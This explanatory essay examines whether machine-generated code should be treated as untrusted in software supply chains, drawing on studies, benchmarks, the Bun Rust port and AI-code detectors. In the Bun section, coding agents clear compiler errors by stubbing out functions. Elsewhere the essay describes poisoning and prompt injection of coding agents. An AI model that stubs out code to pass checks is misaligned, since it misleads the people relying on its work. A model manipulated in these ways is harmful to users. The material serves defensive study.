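# Trust Boundaries Between Human-Written and Machine-Generated Code in Software Supply Chains

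## What does it mean to treat machine-generated code as untrusted?

Machine-generated code is code that a language model writes, whether the model completes a line, writes a whole function, or edits many files as an agent. It reaches users through the software supply chain, the same people, tools, packages and build steps that deliver handwritten code. Engineers already treat some of what passes through that chain as untrusted, such as input from the network or a package from a stranger. They disagree about whether to treat generated code the same way. The question matters more as the share of generated code grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company and found that the share of code changes labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026.

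To treat code as untrusted is to withhold reliance on it until something besides its source supports it. The code may well be fine.

### From a prompt to a user's machine

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a C function that copies a user's name out of a record, and gets this:

```c
char *copy_name(const struct user *u) {
    char *buf = malloc(strlen(u->name) + 1);
    strcpy(buf, u->name);
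    return buf;
}
```

The programmer pastes in the generated code, renames a variable and commits the change. Git, the version-control system that most projects use, records the programmer as the author. The programmer then opens a pull request, a request to merge the change into the project's main branch. A colleague or an automated reviewer looks it over, the tests run, and somebody merges it. A compiler turns the source into machine code and discards the comments. A packaging step bundles the result with other components, and a downstream user installs the bundle.

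After the merge, nothing in the code normally marks the function as a model's work. Some projects record a model's involvement, but only for a whole pull request or commit. The company in the study by He and colleagues puts its "created-by-ai" label on the pull request, so a request that mixes a person's lines with a model's gets one label for all of them. Contributors to the Linux kernel add an "Assisted-by" tag to the commit, and DeVault (2026), in *AI in Linux*, counted just over 1,200 commits with that tag since September 2025. Neither mark normally appears in the built program. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) describes how he tried in July 2026 to confirm that his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a component that models had translated into Rust. He searched the installed file for readable text and found 563 Rust file names. The names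 showed which language the component was written in, but he knew that a model had written the files only because the developer had announced it.

### Boundaries, specifications and three ways to misuse memory

MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program between untrusted and trusted data. Validation logic lets data cross that line. When generated code crosses it, validation is harder than for a string, which can be checked in full, because the check has to cover what the code will do with inputs that nobody has supplied yet.

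Such a check needs a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do or must never do. For a single function, this usually consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition states what the caller must supply, which for `copy_name` is a pointer to a real record that holds a properly terminated name. The postcondition states what the function must then do, which here is to return a new copy of the name that the caller must later free.

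Functional correctness means that the code computes the right result. A safety property, as the term is used here, rules out a kind of bad event whatever the program is for. A version of `copy_name` that returned the wrong user's name could still be safe. Safety properties are convenient for tools because one specification fits many programs, so nobody has to write down what each function is meant to do.

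C programs break three of these properties particularly often. A null-pointer dereference uses an address that points to nothing, and usually crashes the program:

```c
struct user *u = find_user("ada");  /* NULL if there is no such user */
char *s = copy_name(u);             /* copy_name reads u->name */
```

A memory leak loses track of memory without returning it, so a long-running program slowly runs out:

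```c
char *s = copy_name(u);
if (strlen(s) > 32) return -1;      /* this path never frees s */
free(s);
```

A use-after-free touches memory that the program has already given back and may since have reused for something else. Attackers can sometimes turn this into control of the program:

```c
char *s = copy_name(u);
free(s);
puts(s);                            /* s no longer belongs to us */
```

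The calling code is carelessly written in all three snippets. But `copy_name` also has a null-pointer bug, because `malloc` returns NULL when memory runs out and the next line writes through the pointer without checking it. If a person wrote the caller and a model wrote the function, a crash report alone may not show whose code was at fault.

Tools look for such errors in two ways. Static analysis examines code without running it. It can reason about every path, but it has to approximate, so it raises false alarms, and many practical tools also miss errors. Dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs, so its findings are concrete but limited to the executions that took place. Fuzzing, a dynamic method, feeds a program large numbers of random inputs. Livshits (2026) points out in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that the flaws attackers value most tend to be reachable only through long chains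 of rare conditions. A search that finds nothing may not have reached the code where a flaw occurs.

Every guarantee also has a trusted computing base, the parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, such as the analyser, the compiler or a proof checker. An error in any of these parts can invalidate the guarantee without warning.

### Labelled, checked or confined

People use "untrusted" for three policies that a project can adopt separately.

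One way to treat machine-generated code as untrusted is to label it by origin. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to be open about what a tool produced. A label only gives reviewers information, so a project could label `copy_name` and still merge it with its bug intact.

Treating machine-generated code as untrusted can also mean admitting it only after a check. In *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture, Khachaturov (2026) ranks the available checks, none of which requires knowing who wrote the code. He places code review lowest, since its reliability varies. Tests and fuzzing are reliable for the paths they exercise. Type systems and formal proof offer more assurance, though proof takes the most effort. He argues that the less one can trust the author, the less one should rely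 on review and testing.

Confinement restricts what code can do while it runs. Khachaturov recommends running generated functions in a sandbox such as WebAssembly, with no access to files or the network unless somebody grants it. This limits the damage from a flaw that every check missed, but a confined function can still return a wrong answer, such as an incorrect price.

### A generator that errs and a generator under someone's control

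*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an ordinary error. Vendetect, the firm's plagiarism detector, crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and submitted a detailed rewrite, which stopped the crash but also eliminated the program's output. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, on a file system that ignores case. The rewrite failed the project's unit tests, so the usual checks were enough to catch the error.

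An attacker might also manipulate a model, either by poisoning its training data so that it writes a flaw under chosen circumstances or by planting instructions in text that a coding agent will read. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation*, a list of known vulnerabilities, includes an April 2026 advisory about the agent OpenClaw. The software let text from an outside event cross a trust boundary into the system prompt, the channel for trusted instructions, though this particular route required authentication. Attackers can exploit a model's honest errors too. In "slopsquatting", which Khachaturov warns about, an attacker publishes malware under a package name that models tend to invent.

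Tests, fuzzing and spot checks by reviewers work best against accidental mistakes, which aren't placed to avoid detection. An attacker who controls the generator can hide a flaw behind a condition that no test triggers. Using a second model as a reviewer helps catch errors that it wouldn't make itself, but it may read the same planted instructions as the generator. Sandboxes, and static checks that actually cover every execution, work whether a flaw is accidental or deliberate, but only for the properties they enforce or check. Labels depend on honest submitters, so they offer almost no protection against an attacker.

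### Whether origin should matter

The argument for treating generated code differently starts with volume. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, although He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects.

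These figures make a good case for better checks and a weaker one for separate rules for AI-written code. With author, month and size of change held constant, AI-authored requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. The volume of AI-authored changes seems to have reduced scrutiny of all code, including code written by humans. And once nine in ten changes are labeled AI-authored, the label no longer helps a reviewer choose where to look.

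Another argument is that generated code has no author to question. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reported that the kernel developer David Hildenbrand worried that contributors who could not explain their patches would pass his questions back to the tool. In the Vendetect episode, the reviewer had written the recursive function himself, so he knew that its inputs would never make it recurse deeply, a fact that Claude either missed or discounted. The kernel's guidelines try to keep a human in the author's role by requiring submitters to understand their whole submission and to answer reviewers.

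The argument for distrust that depends most on the code's origin is that models may repeat errors across projects. Programmers make different mistakes from one another, but a thousand projects that make similar requests to one model may receive the same flaw, and an attacker who finds it once knows what to search for elsewhere. Trail of Bits asked models from three vendors to translate into Python a one-line C function that adds 1 to a number. All three gave the same answer, and none mentioned that the languages treat overflow differently. This is weak evidence of shared errors, though better evidence that models agree, because C leaves signed overflow undefined and the Python version matches the C wherever the C's behavior is defined.

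The opposing argument is that human code is faulty too, whatever the measured rates, so a project should check all code alike. The Linux kernel project has mostly taken this view. The commit message that introduced its guidelines, in the Linux kernel's *Documentation*, states that they contain no fundamentally new or unique rules. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel engineer at Oracle, objected that language models are not like other tools and need their own rules, as PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* recounts. Linus Torvalds (2026), who leads the project, answered on its mailing list in January that people who send in careless generated patches will not document them as such. He is right about labels, but his point does not apply to checks or confinement, which work even when contributors are dishonest.

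The Linux kernel ended up recording whether AI helped write a patch, without holding such patches to a separate standard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, the policy requires the "Assisted-by" tag and holds the human submitter responsible for any bugs. That seems sensible for a project where people still read the patches. Origin wouldn't matter if a project had a check strong enough for any code, but few projects have one for everything they merge. When reviewers have limited time, origin is one clue about where to focus.

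### The Bun port

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, has already merged generated code without relying on a person to read each line. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he moved its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, supervising up to 64 instances of Claude at a time. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has a conflict of interest, although the code is public.

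Sumner relied mainly on the old program as a specification. He asked for a mechanical translation in which each Rust file behaved like its Zig original. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version, and the models had not made them up to suit their own output. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running.

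The Rust compiler also checked the code. In ordinary "safe" Rust, a use-after-free is a compile-time error. At one stage the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to clear, and some of them got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stubs that compiled but did nothing. Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this.

Two more instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed an object to a C library to close. The library closes such objects a moment later, but Rust freed this one immediately, which would have caused a use-after-free and then a double free. The code had compiled cleanly, but a reviewer caught the bug. The reviewers were the same model as the implementers, so the worry about shared errors fully applies to them. Sumner checked their work and read much of the Rust alongside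 the Zig, but not all of it.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` is a function, so the code inside its parentheses always runs, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from release builds along with everything inside it. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that registered a file for live reloading, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke in some released ones.

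The compiler's guarantee also had gaps. About 4% of the Rust code sits in blocks marked `unsafe`, which permit operations the compiler cannot check, and those blocks belong to the trusted computing base. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026), a second-hand summary of a bug report, reports that two days after the merge someone found a function marked safe that could produce references to memory that was no longer valid. The proposed fix was to mark the function `unsafe`.

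Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project and has a stake in the matter, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why, if the test suite was good enough to validate a million unreviewed lines, it had missed the memory bugs in the Zig code that prompted the port. His objection seems correct about memory safety, since tests check only the paths they run. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the Rust program does what the Zig program did, which is what the suite's assertions mostly test. Most generated code has much less evidence of correctness than this port had, because there is no earlier version, such as an older `copy_name`, to compare it with.

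Users adopted the port before the argument over it was settled. Claude Code shipped with it from 17 June, two months before *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the official release on 20 August. In between, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reported that the number of open pull requests from Bun's own bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, set its own boundary by testing the port for the memory leaks and connection failures it had seen before. It adopted the new version when it did better in those tests, but said the `unsafe` code still needed auditing.

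## Is machine-generated code less safe than human-written code?

Many researchers have tested generated code for security flaws, but few have tested human code in the same way. Without that comparison, a high failure rate may only mean that the tasks were hard or the checker was strict. Pearce and colleagues found in 2022 that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant scenarios were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident in it. But newer models have long since replaced the ones tested in both studies. The more recent studies that include human code have conflicting results, and in one of them the result depends on how the code was checked.

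### One set of tasks, three ways of checking

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared C++ solutions to 851 competitive-programming tasks. Three models from late 2024 and early 2025 wrote 7,223 of the programs: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. Each model tried each task three times, with no instructions about security. Human contestants wrote the other 1,695 programs, at most two per task. These came from a 2021 dataset, which predates the wide use of AI coding assistants.

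| Method | Generated programs with a finding | Human programs with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with cppcheck | 34% to 46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Static analysis with clang-tidy | 28% to 34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Runtime checks (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Bounded model checking (programs with a verdict) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Judging by static analysis, the generated code looks about as safe as the human code, or safer. But most of cppcheck's warnings were about code quality, such as stored values that are never used, and longer programs had more warnings.

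For the runtime checks, Mahmud and colleagues used AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, compiler features that make a running program report errors such as a write past the end of a buffer. Many tasks had no test inputs, so errors in those programs could not appear. Among programs that ran at least one test, 15.5% of 3,967 generated programs and 4.3% of 995 human-written ones reported an error. After adjustment for how many tests each program passed and for the similarity between solutions to the same task, the odds of an error were still 2.15 times as high for generated code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

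The bounded model checker ESBMC covers inputs that no test supplies by turning a program into a logical formula and searching for any input that would break a safety property. It follows each loop for only a fixed number of iterations, in this case ten. It found violations slightly more often in the human-written code than in the machine-generated code.

The methods disagree because they cover different executions. In one Gemma program, ESBMC found that `n - 1` overflows when `n` is the smallest integer, about minus 2.1 billion. The task rules out such a value, and a real run would fail two lines earlier anyway, when it tried to create a list of that length. Another Gemma program counted the iterations of a loop, and on three of its eight tests the counter overflowed after more than two billion iterations. The runtime checks caught this, while ESBMC stopped after ten iterations and reported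 success. Among the programs that ran a test, the runtime checks found errors in 657 and ESBMC in 1,280, but both found errors in only 120. ESBMC also reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs but only about a third of the generated ones, so its percentages for the two groups describe quite different selections of programs.

The runtime result deserves the most weight, since each error happened on a legitimate input. It needs cautious interpretation, though, because a contest had already accepted the human programs, whereas the generated ones were unfiltered first attempts. About 75% of the human programs passed all their public tests, against 19% of the generated ones. Among the programs that passed them all, the generated ones had the lower rate of runtime errors, reversing the overall result, with 14 of 764 (1.8%) against 27 of 748 (3.6%) for the human ones. Mahmud and colleagues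 warn that the passing generated programs are a small, selected group, and they probably come from the easier tasks. But a project would normally consider merging only code that passes its tests, and for such code this comparison provides no evidence that the models did worse.

More than half of the runtime findings in generated code were also integer overflows, which C++ leaves undefined but often don't corrupt memory. Excluding arithmetic errors, there were about 4 findings per 100 generated programs and 1.5 per 100 human-written ones. Use-after-free was equally rare in both, and reads past the end of an array were more common in human-written code.

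### Pull requests in working projects

Contest programs are short, and nobody has to maintain them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) instead examines code from public GitHub projects. It covers 33,596 pull requests that five commercial agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and 4,027 that people opened in some of the same projects. Kraishan searched the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of the 7,708 agent pull requests analyzed and 4.6% of the 1,225 human ones.

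Rates varied a lot among the agents. Cursor's was 1.6% and Claude Code's was 9.5%, though Claude Code's requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 to 96 for the other groups. Like the static analysis of the contest programs, pattern matching can't confirm that a flaw is exploitable, and it misses flaws that depend on context. Some of the "human" requests may contain code that a person pasted from a model.

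Kraishan also looked for reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after each merge. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents were close to the human rate. At the company that He and colleagues followed, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while merged pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level.

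This is real evidence against the fear that AI-written changes would break things widely, but reverts are a weak measure of safety. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. That happens quickly when a feature stops working, but a missing check that only matters to an attacker can stay in place for years. Human review had also thinned at this company, so people had fewer chances to notice problems.

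The figure also doesn't compare AI-written changes with others, because he and colleagues counted the requests that were themselves reverts without tracing each one back to the change it undid. The share of reverts can fall even while the number of problems grows. They estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their former level, while all requests rose to 1.8 times. They interpret the results as showing no sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out problems that take longer to appear.

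### Failure rates without a human baseline

Most of the alarming percentages come from tests of generated code alone. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 500 security-sensitive prompts each. Their tool, COBALT, found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rate of 48.4%, and the worst, GPT-4o, had 62.4%. In 1,055 cases COBALT also produced an input meant to trigger the fault. It did this with Z3, a constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The typical case is a line like this:

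```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Suppose the machine computes the size with 32-bit numbers and an integer takes four bytes. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program then has room for one integer but writes about a billion. Z3 can find such an n quickly.

Blain and Noiseux call these flaws formally proven exploitable, which is too strong. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, the multiplication uses 64-bit numbers, so the same n produces a correct but enormous request. COBALT also lets n take any value, ignoring any limits a caller might place on it. The solver proved that a formula has a solution, not that an attacker can create those conditions in the whole program. Blain and Noiseux did attack seven selected findings in running code, and six of the attacks worked.

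Human programmers might do just as badly on this test. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models omit the overflow check because most C code on the internet does. ESBMC, which also assumes that any input is possible, found violations in 60% of the human-written contest programs for which it could reach a verdict. In a smaller sample, six widely used analysis tools found only 2 of 90 flaws for which Z3 had produced an input. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind COBALT, see this as a failure of the other tools. It could also mean that COBALT reports many things that other toolmakers consider harmless.

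Veracode, which sells code scanning and automated repair, has tested more than 100 models. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average model passed 56% of security tasks, against 55% in the first edition. Veracode says the latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%. According to the company's press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode tested the models without the tools an agent would have and without asking for secure code. The press release gives no score for human programmers.

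The average also depends heavily on the mix of weaknesses Veracode chose to test. Models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83% of those on SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. They passed only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run a script, and 12% of those on log injection, where an attacker forges log entries.

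### Agents working in whole repositories

The coding agents people used in late 2026 could read a project, build it and test their own work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these abilities make their code more secure, using 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task removed the affected function, the affected file or a larger part of the project, and required an agent to write it again. The instructions described what the code should do and did not mention security. Hidden tests checked the functions and then attacked the running program.

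Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The code was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote 207 lines, tested them and fixed a bug. The code passed all 14 functional tests, but the attacks also succeeded because it read the files with a default setting that lets a file create arbitrary objects in the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe setting.

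These low scores don't show that the agents are worse than people at writing secure code. Every task comes from a place where the original code had a vulnerability, so the original developers would have scored zero on security. Wu and colleagues also favored vulnerabilities that took larger fixes. The benchmark measures how often agents avoid vulnerabilities in places where developers are known to have introduced them, and such places are less common in ordinary programming.

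Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working code. Two other models improved by about 16 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux had found that a similar instruction lowered the vulnerability rate by only 4 points, but they tested older models and used a stricter definition of a flaw. Users of recent agents have little reason to omit the sentence.

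Some of the flaws were copies of human ones. Experts who read 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Agents also copy from other code in the project they are working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 tasks in five C and C++ projects. For each task, the researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked an agent to fill the gap. The two versions of each task differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

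GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of 100 attempts when similar existing code was secure, and in 42% when it was not. The average drop across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points, and every model dropped by at least 25. In a separate test with web applications, where the neighboring code was unrelated to the task, insecure code lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4 points, and secure code raised it by 4.4. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed but did not close the gap in the C and C++ projects.

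The C and C++ tests were lenient, since Sun and colleagues accepted any code that compiled and then tried one known attack on it. The size of the drop is still convincing because the task never changed. The drop also makes it harder to say in general whether machines write less safe code, since the same agent can write safer code in one repository than in another. When the researchers asked agents to explain a vulnerable choice, the agents cited existing code in 76.5% of cases. When asked to review what they had written, they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. A separate review step therefore seems worthwhile, even with the same model.

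### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Another approach starts from flaws that have already reached users. The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech tracks published vulnerabilities introduced by AI tools on its *Vibe Security Radar* (2026). It scanned 46,831 security advisories and found 78 such vulnerabilities between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives monthly counts of such vulnerabilities added to the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities: 6 in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

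*About Vibe Security Radar* (2026) describes how the lab arrives at these numbers. The lab starts from the commit that fixed a vulnerability and uses Git's history to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines. It then checks that commit for the signature of one of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line. Finally, it uses a language model to judge whether the commit caused the flaw.

The count is almost certainly too low. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and the lab can't detect tools that leave no signature. Guessing the author from the style of the code would recover some of the missing cases, but the result would depend on how accurate the guesses were.

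The rise from January to March is hard to interpret because people were also using these tools more. A single busy project can also affect the count. For example, five of the ten latest entries concerned OpenClaw. Comparing AI tools with people would require knowing how much code each wrote in the affected projects and how many vulnerabilities each introduced. The radar has only a partial count of the vulnerabilities introduced by AI tools. It does establish that serious flaws in generated code have reached released software.

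### Missing, hijackable and outdated components

A function can be correct in every line and still import a dangerous package. One way this happens is slopsquatting, in which attackers publish malicious packages under names that models invent. To find such names, an attacker only needs to ask a model ordinary programming questions and check which packages in its answers don't exist.

In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) measured how common such names are. They sent 439,138 prompts based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow to four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1). On average across all the ways of asking, 33% to 53% of the packages these models named did not exist. The figure depends heavily on the question. For GPT-4o mini and Python, it was 8.4% when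 the prompt only asked for help with a problem and 37.1% when it asked for a package. For PHP, many of the packages counted as missing were real, but the models gave only part of their names.

The same thing happens with web domains, GitHub accounts and plugins for build systems. GPT-4o mini recommended loading a file from camanjs.com, which had once belonged to a real JavaScript package that still had 433 downloads a week. The domain's registration had lapsed, so anybody could have bought it and served malicious code from it.

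The results for build plugins were much worse. When Li and Gao asked for configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects automatically, between 70% and 96% of the plugins in the answers did not exist. An attacker could have registered 15% to 35% of the GitHub account names given for those plugins. A malicious plugin is especially dangerous because it runs during the build and may be able to alter the finished software even if the source code is sound.

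Other components existed but were out of date. Between 4.6% and 7.0% of the third-party resources that the models suggested had known vulnerabilities, and owners had abandoned 2.6% to 4.7% of the suggested packages. Human programmers also use outdated components. Li and Gao cite an earlier finding that 37% of websites use at least one JavaScript library with a known vulnerability. Models are more likely than people to invent names, since a person usually finds a package before writing code that uses it.

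Different models seldom invented the same package names. On average, two models shared only 0.6% of these names, though the two Llama models shared 11%. An attacker would therefore have to target a particular model or family, which is consistent with the concern that one model may repeat its own mistakes across many projects.

In one test, asking the model to confirm that each package existed and then rewrite the code with only the confirmed ones cut invented packages from 146 of 1,925 to 57 of 1,569. Looking the names up in the package registry is more reliable. A current agent that tries to install a package will also get an error if it doesn't exist, so the old rates probably overstate how many invented names now end up in finished projects. But once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup and the installation both succeed. Maintainers then need to check who published the package,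 or accept only packages from an approved list.

### Which models, languages and tasks

Stronger models seem to write safer code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, includes new tests of thirteen models from October 2026. The leading closed models produced correct and secure code for 73% to 75% of the function-sized tasks in the CWEval benchmark, compared with 45% to 49% for the weakest group of open models. On BaxBench, which asks for whole web applications, the figures were 56% to 59% and 26% to 33%. Both benchmarks require the code to work as well as to be secure, so a model can score higher just by making fewer ordinary mistakes. But stronger models also had fewer security issues per thousand lines. Veracode's flat average is consistent with this, because it combines strong and weak models and its best model scored well above the rest.

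The kind of weakness matters more than the programming language. Veracode's pass rates were 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Wu and colleagues found working and secure code in 30% of tasks in C and in Python, 18% in Java and 10% in PHP, but they attribute much of the difference to the vulnerabilities in each language's tasks. Agents did best on memory safety, at 34%, where the defense is usually a check close to the code they are writing. They did worst where the defense is a policy that nobody had stated. They almost never kept a server from fetching an address chosen by an attacker (2.4%) or from returning data it should not reveal (0.7%). The reminder to write secure code barely helped with either.

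The direct evidence for C++ is that fairly weak models made more runtime errors in their first drafts than people made in accepted solutions, but this difference did not appear among programs that passed their tests. In Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, agents' pull requests up to mid-2025 had somewhat fewer suspicious patterns than people's, and whether they had more reverts depended on the agent. Wu, Sun and Veracode did not have human programmers do the same tasks in their tests, so it is still unknown whether the best agents of 2026 write safer code than people do. A project that uses agents can still write down which addresses a server may contact and who may see which data, since these tests found that agents rarely supply those rules themselves.

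## Can anyone tell which code a machine wrote?

People can sometimes tell which code a machine wrote, if the tool left a record and nobody removed it. Without a record, they have to guess from the code itself, and those guesses are too unreliable for a project to use in choosing which code to check. This is a problem for any trust boundary based on whether a person or a machine wrote the code. Missing records also limit safety research, since Georgia Tech's radar could only count flaws from tools that had signed their commits.

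Besides such records, evidence could come from detectors, which infer origin from the finished code, or from watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a model adds as it writes.

### Detectors

Early detectors relied on the assumption that models write more predictable code than people do. They used a language model to measure how likely each token (a word or piece of one) in a file was, and flagged files whose tokens were unusually likely. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six methods of this kind on code from recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. On average, all six did about as well as random guessing.

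Their own detector uses two versions of one small language model, the first trained further on machine-written files and the second on human-written files. It gives each token this score:

```
score = log P(token | earlier tokens, machine-trained version)
      − log P(token | earlier tokens, human-trained version)
```

A closing bracket that any programmer would type is likely under both versions, so its score is close to zero. A comment phrased the way models phrase comments gets a positive score. In its simplest form, the detector averages the scores over the whole file.

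Xu and colleagues set their detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files. At that setting, the best version caught 48% of the files that contained generated code. The false-alarm rate stayed low, between 0.55% and 0.81%, on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. But when a model had filled gaps inside a person's file, which is how many people use these tools, the detector was only somewhat better than calling every file human. It was also much less reliable on single lines, wrongly flagging 17% of the human-written ones. The detector relied heavily on comments, and removing them cut the share of files caught by the simplest version from 47% to 21%.

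Detectors do worse on kinds of code they were not trained on. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of detectors on Python, Java and C++ solutions to algorithmic problems. The average score was 0.63 out of 1 on similar code, but fell to 0.42 on other languages and 0.20 on other kinds of software. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test as a whole. Their best classifier for mixed human and machine code labeled 58% of it as entirely machine-written.

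A detector's accuracy can also make it look better than it is. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, found that two older detectors labeled almost every program as AI-generated, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Djire concludes that detectors expire as models change. The test is weak evidence for that, because it included only 18 human-written programs and the AI-generated ones came from models from around 2023, about as old as the detectors.

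Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested detection under realistic conditions. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the signatures that agents leave, and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. Given one random commit of each kind, the best detector rated the agent's more likely to be machine-made 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so even a modest rate of false alarms among the rest produced more false alarms than correct detections. At best, 33% of flagged commits came from agents. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the study counted every commit without a recognized signature as human, and agents probably made some of those.

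Most of the signal came from the size of the change and the length of the commit message, not from the code. The typical commit message had 73 words when Claude Code wrote it and 10 when a person did. These features are easy to change, and detection of Copilot's commits got much worse within ten months as fewer of them carried its standard merge text. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first but can't replace a record of authorship made at the time.

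### A survey that relied on a detector

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, used a detector to estimate how much of the code in well-known projects was written by models and how many vulnerabilities those models had introduced. They examined the files changed in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories between January 2022 and mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries.

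Their detector combines five existing ones, which were built for ordinary text. The most precise one runs first and flags any file for which its confidence exceeds 90%. All five then score the remaining files, with the first one counting double. Wang and colleagues tested the combination on about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010 and an equal number that 11 models had written for 165 programming tasks. It caught 72.2% of the generated files (its recall), and 71.6% of the files it flagged were generated (its precision).

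In the GitHub projects, the share of files flagged as AI-generated ranged from 25.42% for Java to 45.43% for TypeScript. Grouped by purpose, the share was 38.64% for documentation, 34.45% for core logic, 22.31% for tests and 9.65% for configuration and data. The figures for core logic and tests conflict with the paper's abstract, which describes core logic as mostly left to people and AI use as concentrated in tests.

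Wang and colleagues do not correct these shares for the detector's errors, but their published figures are enough to try it. Take 1,000 generated files and 1,000 human ones. A recall of 0.722 means that the detector flags 722 of the generated files. For its precision to be 0.716, it must also flag about 286 of the human ones, a false-positive rate of 0.286. If the true share of generated files in a project is p, then:

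```
flagged share = 0.722 × p + 0.286 × (1 − p)

p = (flagged share − 0.286) / (0.722 − 0.286)
```

| Language | Share flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.43% | 39% |
| C# | 45.36% | 38% |
| JavaScript, PHP, HTML, Jupyter notebooks | about 33% | about 10% |
| C | 27.33% | −3% |
| Java | 25.42% | −7% |

A negative share is impossible. The detector flagged fewer Java and C files than it should have if people had written all of them.

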